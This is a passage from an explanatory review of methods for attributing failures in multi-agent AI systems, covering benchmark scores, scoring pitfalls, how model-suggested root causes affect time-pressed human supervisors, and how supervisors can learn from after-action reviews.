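Reading the whole log helps the model compare the agents, but it has trouble picking out one step from a long text. Going step by step makes it look at each step closely, but it must judge each one before seeing whether a later step repaired the mistake. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, the step accuracy of all three methods fell close to zero.

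The diagnoses were more useful when combined across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the Magentic-One runs. A team deciding which agent to improve can therefore tolerate errors that would mislead a supervisor investigating a single failed run.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows how often each method identified the right step without being given the correct answer to the task.

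| Runs in Who&When | GPT-4o, best of the three ways | Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | Claude Opus 5, influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled systems, up to 10 steps | 17% | 46% | 55% |
| Magentic-One, up to 130 steps | 9% | 22% | 29% |

An influence graph is a map of the run that an AI agent draws before anyone looks for the cause. The agent groups the steps into larger actions, notes what each action received and produced, and links two actions if the later one used something from the earlier one that is connected with the failure. A second agent starts at a suspicious action and works backwards along the links. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. In the example of the wrong quote, it would go from the total in the email to the calculation, and perhaps on to the old price list. But it has to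 name a single step, so its answer would leave out one of the two faults.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, because small differences in set-up matter a lot. Given the raw log, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found the right step in 21% of the shorter runs. This rose to 48% when Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, a change that added no information. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives 39% for the same model on the same runs. CHIEF, an earlier method that also builds a graph, has a published score of 29% on the Magentic-One runs using a DeepSeek model. When Bakish and colleagues ran its code with Claude Opus 5, CHIEF scored 19%.

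The best score on the Magentic-One runs has also stopped rising. A method from 2025 had already reached 29% with GPT-4o. The dataset may be part of the reason, since *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers can't reliably find the cause from the logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. The uncertain labels may also hold scores down.

Results vary even more on newer test sets. *ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent steps so that the faulty one stands out. This method found the faulty step in 27% of the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, the dataset that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* introduced, and in 84% of runs in another dataset, AFTraj-2K. A supervisor can't tell from either number how well the method would work on their own system.

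### Giving the model more to work with

TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three agent systems. Unlike Who&When, it records what each agent received as well as what it produced. An AI agent that searched these full traces named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. The published 76% gain in step accuracy is relative, from 17% to 30%. Inputs matter in the case of the wrong quote because a log of outputs would contain the price of €12.40 but not necessarily the file it came from. A full trace would include the file and perhaps its date.

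TraceElephant also comes with working copies of the systems, so a model can test possible causes by replaying runs. This raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Judging by the published percentages, that is 73 correct diagnoses instead of 67. The improvement is small compared with the gain from fuller traces, which require no reruns.

Even with full traces, the models were poor at locating early errors. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% for errors late in the run, 19% for those in the middle and 8% for early ones. A hurried supervisor who reads the trace backwards also tends to miss early errors, so the models are least accurate on the errors that the supervisor most needs help finding.

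#### Checking each step against constraints

In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes constraints that state what should be true at each step of the agent's run. Some constraints come from tool descriptions and the organisation's rules, and others from what has happened so far in the run. For example, if an agent looks up a product and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, a constraint requires that number to match the count of options in the tool's reply. AgentRx checks some constraints with ordinary code and others with a language model, and records each violation with its evidence. It then calls the model again to find the cause. Acting as judge, the model reads the record and the trace, and names the first failure from which the run didn't recover.

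| Failed runs | Right step, judge alone | Right step, best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 30% | 43% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80% | 83% |
| Magentic-One | 33% | 36% |
| Runs from two earlier datasets | 52% | 62% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over a prompt adapted from Who&When. Compared with the same judge without the added evidence, AgentRx gained between 2 and 13 percentage points. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because the best version of AgentRx differed from one group of runs to the next. For the cloud incidents, the best version used only a checklist of failure types and no constraints.

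In the wrong quote, a constraint that the total must equal the quantity times the unit price would catch the rounding at step 6. The use of the old price list would go undetected unless someone had also written a constraint that prices must come from the current list.

Real violations can also lead the judge to the wrong cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator based its plan on a PDF download that had not happened. The added evidence instead pointed to a safety filter that blocked the agents at step 51. The judge made the familiar mistake of naming a symptom, the filter, as the cause, but this time it had evidence to cite for the wrong answer.

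#### Narrowing the scope first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, have the model first identify the part of the log that contains the failure, then look for the exact step within it. Their best reported result is a 24.27% improvement in step accuracy on Who&When, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain.

Zhang and colleagues had tried a simpler version with GPT-4o. They asked the model to name the agent at fault from the whole log, then had it go through only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy rose from 7.9% with the step-by-step method to 12.3%, while token use rose from about 88,000 to 149,000. If the model picks the wrong agent first, the second stage can't find the right step.

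The first stage may be more useful to a supervisor. Someone who learns that the error lies between steps 30 and 40 can read those steps and form their own view. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when given the whole log, came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of the Magentic-One runs, but rarely named the exact step.

### Rules that read nothing

A method can score well without reading a log if the labels tend to mark the same position in every log. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, it matched 67%, 88% and 96% of the labels and beat every other method they tested, including GPT-4o as a judge.

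Most of these runs had no point of no return, so Naagarajan and Streif instead labelled the point where the agent gave up. That point is usually at the end, which is why the rule did so well. Rules based on position did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm a decisive step.

A model can therefore be scored as wrong for a sensible answer. The judges tended to pick an earlier root cause where the label marked the moment the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model to use their labeling convention, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. The runs were the same, so most of the improvement reflects the changed definition of a root cause.

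They propose that researchers report how far a method exceeds the best rule based only on position:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

There are three candidate rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. To keep the comparison fair, the best rule is chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half.

By this standard, the original results on Who&When look very weak. Always naming the last step is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs, more than any of the three ways of asking GPT-4o. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) tested another simple rule, always naming the longest step, which is right in 11 of the 58 runs (19%). Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log is right in 13, and the influence graph, the best current method on these long runs, is right in 17.

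On the shorter runs, the influence graph is right 55% of the time and a random guess 19%, so the progress there is clearly real even after the correction. Any score reported without such a comparison, including the 84% on AFTraj-2K, is hard to interpret.

### Stopping at the first anomaly

When a system has several problems, models often settle on the first one they notice. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The agents could inspect a live system, and in half of the tests the researchers added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a short network delay.

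All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. Noise lowered the diagnosis success rate for all four combinations of agent and model, by about 10 points for three and 2 for the fourth. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the disturbance it was already pursuing, which in people we would call anchoring.

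The agents also tended to stop after finding part of the answer. In some tests, an overload sustained itself because every failed request led to more requests. Two conditions combined to cause it, and no agent identified both. An AI model diagnosing why the quote was wrong could likewise report the rounding and never check the price list. This is an inference, because the tests used live cloud services, where an agent can choose what to look at, rather than agent traces.

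The agents repaired the fault less often after a wrong diagnosis (22% to 62% of cases) than after a correct one (68% to 89%). When they succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis, they had sometimes recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy, and sometimes kept trying until something worked. So here too, a successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. GPT-6.1 Sol's results in ReplayRCA also showed that a model that can explain a failure well afterwards wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

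### What a suggestion does for a hurried person

Scores like these compare a model's answer with a label, so they don't measure whether a suggested cause makes a supervisor faster, more accurate or only more confident. To find out, researchers would have to give people failed runs with known causes, along with a right suggestion, a wrong one or none, and vary the time limit. Barke and colleagues warn that people may trust explanations too much, but didn't test this.

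Whether a suggestion saves time depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose it is right with probability p, checking it takes c minutes, and tracing the failure without help takes t minutes. A supervisor who checks the suggestion first and starts from scratch if it is wrong needs on average

c + (1 − p) × t

minutes. This is less than t only if c < p × t. In and colleagues' experts needed about 31 minutes for a Magentic-One run, and the best methods are right 29% of the time, so the check has to take less than 9 minutes. For the shorter runs, with 14 minutes and 55%, the limit is just under 8. The calculation assumes that the check always gives the right answer. It also hides the risk under a deadline, because a supervisor who has 15 minutes and spends 5 of them on a wrong suggestion has only 10 left.

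How AI diagnoses affect supervisors' accuracy depends on how many wrong ones they accept. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people under a timer who saw the AI's advice immediately followed 59% of its flawed answers. If supervisors did the same with a model that was right 29% of the time, and accepted every right answer, then in 100 failures they would accept 42 wrong diagnoses and 29 right ones. With a model that was right 55% of the time, they would accept about 27 wrong ones and 55 right ones. Supervisors might be warier of a model they knew to be unreliable, but a diagnosis is also harder to check than a puzzle answer.

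Even so, people under time pressure in that experiment scored much higher with the advice than without it, though they saved almost no time. But the advice was correct about twice as often as current methods are on long agent runs.

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate, as fraud reviewers did when Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed them charts of a model's reasons. The reviews in *MASIF* come closest to the supervisor's situation. The reviewers kept most of the model's marks, but the reviews don't show whether they did so because the marks were good or because seeing the marks first anchored their judgment.

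A root cause suggested by a model will probably help on short runs, where the model is right about half the time and the supervisor can check the suggestion quickly. On long runs, there is a serious risk that it will make a hurried supervisor more confident but no more accurate.

### A culprit, a list or the evidence

The same diagnosis can reach the supervisor in different forms. For the wrong quote, they might look like this:

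| Form | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| One named culprit | Calculating agent, step 6 |
| Ranked list | Step 6, step 3, step 9 |
| Evidence without a verdict | The file gives €12.40, but the calculation uses €12. The price list is not the current one. |

A diagnosis that names a single faulty step is the quickest to read and act on, but it leaves out the price list. It also doesn't tell the supervisor what to check next if step 6 turns out to be fine. A model that has to name a faulty step may name one even when there is none. When Naagarajan and Streif prompted a Mistral model to judge whether customer-service runs had failed, it labeled 99% of them as failures, including nearly all the successful ones.

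A ranked list can include both faults, and many methods could easily produce one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, scores every step and names the highest-scoring one. But high accuracy figures for such lists can be misleading. *ReCast* counts how often the right step is among the top five, and in a run of ten steps, five random steps would include it half the time. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* counts how often the cause is in the top 20% of the list, which still leaves 26 steps to check in a run of 130. Even with a list, a supervisor who stops at the first real fault will get no further than step 6.

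Supervisors who are shown evidence without a diagnosis can check a specific claim, such as the date of a price list, without first accepting or rejecting a conclusion about the cause. Evidence takes longer to interpret than a diagnosis, and the choice of evidence can still mislead them, as the safety filter did in AgentRx.

*Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared similar designs using AI agents instead of people. The agents investigated 375 failures in cloud services. Some had tools that returned ready-made diagnoses, others had tools that returned measurements or signs of unusual behaviour, and one group had to write its own analysis code. With the strongest model, agents given ready-made diagnoses found the right component 82.8% of the time, compared with 85.4% for agents that wrote their own code, but they took less than half as long.

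Adding more kinds of tool sometimes made the agents better at identifying the type of failure but worse at finding its location. In some cases, an agent received the correct diagnosis but abandoned it after looking at more evidence. More evidence therefore does not always help an AI agent, though people might weigh it differently.

For a supervisor with 15 minutes, the best compromise seems to be a list of two or three steps, each with one piece of evidence that takes a minute or two to check. Such a list can include a second fault, and a wrong suggestion wastes little time. This is a judgement based on the error rates above, not on a test with supervisors. It also assumes that the supervisor will check every step on the list, even after finding a fault in the first.

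## Learning from review, demonstration and feedback

A supervisor in the middle of a failure has little time to learn. Between failures there is time to practise, and three kinds of information could help. After the wrong quote, for example, a supervisor could get:

- feedback on the outcome: the quote was €220 too low
- feedback on how the task works: the calculating agent multiplies whatever price it receives, so an error of €0.70 in the price becomes an error of €140 in the total
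- a demonstration: a recording of an experienced colleague tracing a similar failure, showing which steps they opened and in what order

Most of the experiments that compare these ways of learning had people control a simulated system, such as a water plant or a battle. None of those described below had people trace an agent failure, so any conclusions about tracing are inferences.

### Slow practice for a fast task

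In *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, Gonzalez describes an experiment she published in 2004, in which 33 students ran a simulated water plant. Water arrived at times they couldn't foresee, and they had to pump it through the system by its deadlines, with at most five pumps running at once. Everyone practised for two days and took a test on the third.

| Group | Days 1 and 2 | Day 3 |
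|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 trials of 8 minutes a day | 6 trials of 8 minutes |
| Slow | 2 trials of 24 minutes a day | 6 trials of 8 minutes |

Both groups practised for 96 minutes, in which the fast group completed 12 trials and the slow group only 4. On the third day, the slow group did better, although it had never practised at the speed used that day.

*Learning Under High Cognitive Workload* (Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere, 1999) apparently describes the same experiment, since the number of participants and the schedule match. It therefore adds detail but is not a replication. The researchers counted the buckets of water that missed a deadline. The groups began at about the same level, and the slow group improved faster (p = 0.002). Slow practice mainly helped people who scored below average on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Low scorers who practised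 fast learned little in three days, while the speed of practice made very little difference for high scorers.

A related experiment with 51 students varied the workload instead of the speed. For two days, one group ran only the water plant, while the other did two extra tasks at the same time. On the third day both groups had the full workload, and the group that had practised with the lighter workload performed more accurately. In *Task Workload and Cognitive Abilities in Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez found that a high workload harmed performance most among people with lower cognitive ability.

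Gonzalez concludes that training under realistic time pressure and workload is a bad idea, at least at first. In her theory, people who control a changing system learn mainly by remembering cases. Each case consists of a situation, a decision and how well it turned out, and people reuse the cases whose situations most resemble the current one. Slow practice gives them time to consider more alternatives, so they have more cases to draw on when they have to be quick.

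The experiment may overstate how far such learning carries over. Lerch and colleagues note that the water arrived in the same pattern in every trial, so the slow group may have learned that pattern especially well rather than how to run water plants in general. They also compared each decision with standard scheduling rules, such as serving the tank with the least time to spare. People followed the rules less as they improved, and the decline was steeper in the slow group. This suggests that people were learning what worked in particular situations, which may be less useful to a supervisor of agents, who will rarely meet exactly the same failure twice.

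Varied practice may help supervisors recognise unfamiliar failures. In luggage-screening experiments that Gonzalez describes, people who had practised on a wide variety of forbidden objects were better at spotting new ones than those who had practised on a narrow set. A team could collect old failures with known causes, such as an outdated file, a faked tool call and two mistakes that cause harm only in combination. Supervisors could trace these without a deadline at first and with one later. It's probably best to keep the slow sessions apart from urgent work, because participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study kept hurrying after the timer was removed. If the team records how long each diagnosis takes and whether it is right, it can also plot a time-reliability curve for its own supervisors.

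### Watching a skilled person

In an experiment published in 2005, Gonzalez compared four kinds of feedback on a real-time control task. People got the feedback on the first day and did the task without it on the second.

| Group | What people saw on the first day | Second day, compared with outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Their result | – |
| Detailed outcome | Their result, broken down into steps | No better |
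| Own replay | A replay of the trial they had just finished | No better |
| Skilled replay | A replay of a highly skilled player's trial | Better |

Early on, people who got the detailed breakdown did worse than those who saw only their result. Gonzalez thinks this was because the task kept running while they studied the details, leaving them less time to consider alternatives. The group that watched a skilled player pulled ahead about halfway through the practice trials and stayed ahead after the replays stopped. Both replay groups spent time watching, so the difference between them probably comes from whose trial they watched. She attributes it to people rehearsing their own poor decisions when they watch themselves. She gives the order of the groups but not their scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

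She describes no group that got an explanation of how the system worked. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1993) tested something closer to that with people managing simulated software projects. Those who got cognitive feedback (broadly, information about how the task works and how their own judgements relate to it) performed best. Those who got guidance before they acted came second, and those who learned only the outcome performed poorly.

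Explanations may help less under time pressure. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* reports two studies of real-time decision making in which some kinds of support made people perform worse, possibly because they already had to divide their attention between watching the system and deciding what to do next, and the support tool gave them a third thing to attend to.

Written advice takes less work to produce than a demonstration, but the one small trial of it had mixed results. In *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario*, Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger had 22 students defend an airfield in a computer game ten times. Before each battle everyone predicted their chance of winning, and one group then read ten pieces of advice from an army officer with 22 years of experience. One was to deal with attack helicopters at once, using soldiers with missiles.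 The advice did not reliably improve the predictions or the share of battles won.

The group with the advice did win more quickly in the second half of the session, but the published statistics imply that this comparison covers only 13 people, presumably those who won at least once in each half. Gonzalez and colleagues also note that performance improved significantly over the ten battles with the advice but not without it. However, the two trends were similar, and the paper reports no test of the difference. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that novices might learn more if they saw an expert carry out the advice. This suggestion is consistent with the 2005 result but doesn't confirm it, because no group in the trial watched a demonstration.

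A demonstration could be a screen recording of a colleague tracing a failed run. In the quote run, the colleague might open the email, go to the calculation, notice that €12.40 has become €12, and then still check the date of the price list, which a novice would probably not do. A recording may also show habits that the colleague wouldn't think to mention. Gonzalez points out that people who have learned to control a complex system often can't say how they do it. The recording can't show what the colleague was thinking, so it would help if, before opening each step, they said what they expected to find.

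### After-action review of an agent's run

Armies use after-action reviews to learn from exercises. The participants discuss what they expected, what happened, why it happened and what to change. To apply this to AI agents, a reviewer goes through a recorded run and does four things at each step:

1. State what you expected. Before opening the step, write down what the agent should do with what it received. "A total of €2,480" is useful because it can turn out to be wrong, while "it works out the total" hardly can.
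2. See what the agent did. Read the original entry, not a summary, because a summary may repeat the agent's own account.
3. Explain the difference. List the possible reasons and look for evidence of each. If the research agent returned an old price, it may have found two price lists and picked the wrong one, or it may have found only one.
4. Decide what to change. Write down the change, who will make it, and which later runs will show whether it worked.

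For the wrong quote, the review might produce these notes:

| Step | Expected | What the agent did | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Return the current price, €13.10 | Returned €12.40 | An old price list was still on file | Remove the old list |
| 6 | Multiply €12.40 by 200 to get €2,480 | Arrived at €2,400 | The agent rounds unit prices down | Stop the rounding |
| 9 | Copy the total of €2,400 and send it | Did so | No difference | None to this agent |

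At step 6, the reviewer asks what the calculating agent should have done with the price it received. A reviewer who expected the correct total of €2,620 would blame that agent for the whole €220 error, although €140 of it was already in the input. The reviewer finds both faults by continuing to the last step.

The reviewer writes down what they expect first to reduce anchoring, since someone who has already seen €12.40 in a tidy message can easily accept it as the price. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people under a timer copied less of the AI's flawed advice when they had to give their own answer first, which is some support for this approach.

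The expectation can also be wrong, and work by In and colleagues shows that two analysts can reasonably expect different things. A difference between the expectation and the action is therefore only a reason to look more closely. A replay with an unchanged rerun can then show whether the step mattered.

Predicting what will happen is probably not enough to learn from. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants repeatedly predicted an agent's next move and then saw what it did, but their predictions did not improve. Everyone made predictions, so the experiment can't show whether predicting helped them understand the agent. But it suggests that reviewers shouldn't skip the third step, explaining why their expectation failed.

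In the 2005 experiment, people who watched replays of their own trials kept no advantage afterwards, which is also a reason for supervisors not to review only their own diagnoses. An after-action review asks for more than watching, but a supervisor who always starts a diagnosis with the last agent may start there in the review too. A team could have two people review the same run separately and compare notes, ideally with one more experienced than the other.

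At two minutes per step, reviewing the nine-step quote run takes 18 minutes, and reviewing a 90-step run takes three hours. For long runs, a reviewer could at first review only the steps where one agent hands something to another, then add others if the notes don't explain the result.

### Showing people what their decisions contributed

Players in Parakh and Feigh's naval game had little more than a running score to learn from. The researchers suggest an interface that shows what each decision contributed to the result. They also suggest adapting feedback to each person's behavior, because people differ in which biases they have and how strong those biases are. They leave testing both aids to future work. They asked players what else the AI advisers should have told them, such as the reasons for a suggestion or whether an adviser had information about the other region, but they don't report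 the answers.

The first of these aids must display correct contributions, and the naval experiment lacked a reliable method for calculating them. Replays or Shapley values could provide better numbers, but they require many runs, so they are more practical in a review than during an incident.

An older experiment gives some indirect support for feedback on smaller parts of a task. In *Feedback Design for the Control of a Dynamic Multitasking System* (Neth, Khemlani and Gray, 2008), people controlled a simulated system with several tasks. Some saw a running measure of their overall performance, and others saw feedback only on the system's most recent state. Both groups improved with practice, but the second group did better and looked at the feedback more. Such feedback quickly shows people the current state, but it doesn't show that a launch in minute 2 caused a loss in minute 5, which is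 the harder problem in the naval game and in tracing.

A system has to measure a person's bias before it can adapt feedback to it. Each player of the naval game supplied at most five pairs of consecutive games, which is too few to separate a personal habit from chance. Feedback based on a mistaken measurement could also make people perform worse. Parakh and Feigh treat a switch to later attacks as a misdirected correction, but by the reconstructed counts, late attacks ended badly less often than early ones. A system built on their interpretation might have discouraged players from making a sensible change. Parakh and Feigh also mention earlier findings that personalised systems can strengthen people's existing biases.

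There is little evidence on adaptive training. In 2013, McDermott and Gronowski compared training that adapted to how people reached their decisions with training that adapted only to how well they performed. The difference was marginal overall, but among people who started at a low level of difficulty, those whose training adapted to how they reached decisions made better plans. The study concerned planning and predates the naval experiment, so it doesn't test what Parakh and Feigh propose.

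A team could more simply list each supervisor's diagnoses next to the causes that replays later confirmed. If someone had blamed the last agent in eight of ten failures and been right in two, the list would show it without any model of their psychology. With only a few failures a year, though, the list would take a long time to become informative.

### How reviews can mislead

#### Knowing how it ended

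Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once we know an outcome, how easy it was to foresee. A reviewer who knows that the quote was too low will immediately be suspicious of the €12.40 price, which looked ordinary to the supervisor on duty.

The same applies to the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who knows about the attack will read the alert of 27 June as a clear warning. OpenAI's responders did find the message board that day, but whether they should have stopped the run depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. A reviewer who looks only at the alert that preceded the attack can't judge whether they should have. If reviewers conclude that the supervisor should have paid more attention, they may leave the agents and their safeguards unchanged.

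A team can check whether the warning sign was obvious by showing other supervisors the trace only up to the moment of the decision, mixed in with runs that went well, and asking which runs they would stop. Canale and Soulis tested AI models in a similar way. If most supervisors let the failing run continue, the sign was not obvious, and the team needs a better alarm more than it needs a more careful supervisor.

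Hindsight also biases the first step of an after-action review, writing down what the agent was expected to do, because a reviewer who knows the outcome will say they expected the agent to avoid the mistake. Someone who doesn't know the outcome can write the expectations instead. For risky steps, such as sending a quote, the team can write the expectations when it sets up the system.

#### Agents that have changed

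Learning from past cases only helps while the system keeps behaving as it did. A lesson such as "the calculating agent rounds down" is out of date once somebody replaces the agent's model or rewrites its instructions. A supervisor who remembers the lesson may then start by checking an agent that no longer makes the mistake.

Even agents with the same role can need different repairs. In Tang and colleagues' economic simulation, replacing the highest-scoring actions lowered the risk with one language model and raised it with another. Learning what to compare will therefore probably stay useful longer than learning which agent to suspect. For example, comparing the price with the current list is a good check whichever model fetches the price.

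A team can also keep old failures as tests and run each one several times after an update, because a single run could miss an intermittent failure. If the agents now pass a test reliably, supervisors no longer need to check for that fault first.

#### Leaving out the runs that went well

Suppose the quoting system has sent 1,000 quotes, of which 50 were wrong. The team reviews all 50 and finds that in 45 of them, no agent had reread the price list. It looks as if skipping this check causes most of the failures. But the agents may skip it just as often when the quote is right:

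| | Wrong quotes | Right quotes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent reread the list | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| An agent reread the list | 5 | 95 | 5% |

The review of failures found that the step occurs in 90% of cases where a quote is wrong. To judge whether the step is dangerous, the team needs to know how often the quote is wrong when the step occurs and when it doesn't. Here the quote is wrong 5% of the time in both cases, so making the agents reread the list might take time without preventing any errors.

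Equal shares don't prove that the step is harmless, either. If agents reread the list mainly for complicated quotes, the check may prevent errors in the quotes most likely to contain them. Replaying the same runs with and without the check would show which explanation is right. The shares are also of little use in explaining an individual failure. In the quote run, rereading the list would have helped only if the agent had compared it with the current prices.

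The comparison works only if the runs that passed actually succeeded. Many agent failures are silent, so some runs marked as successful will contain wrong answers. A team that picks ten quotes marked as successful for comparison therefore has to check the price and total in each.
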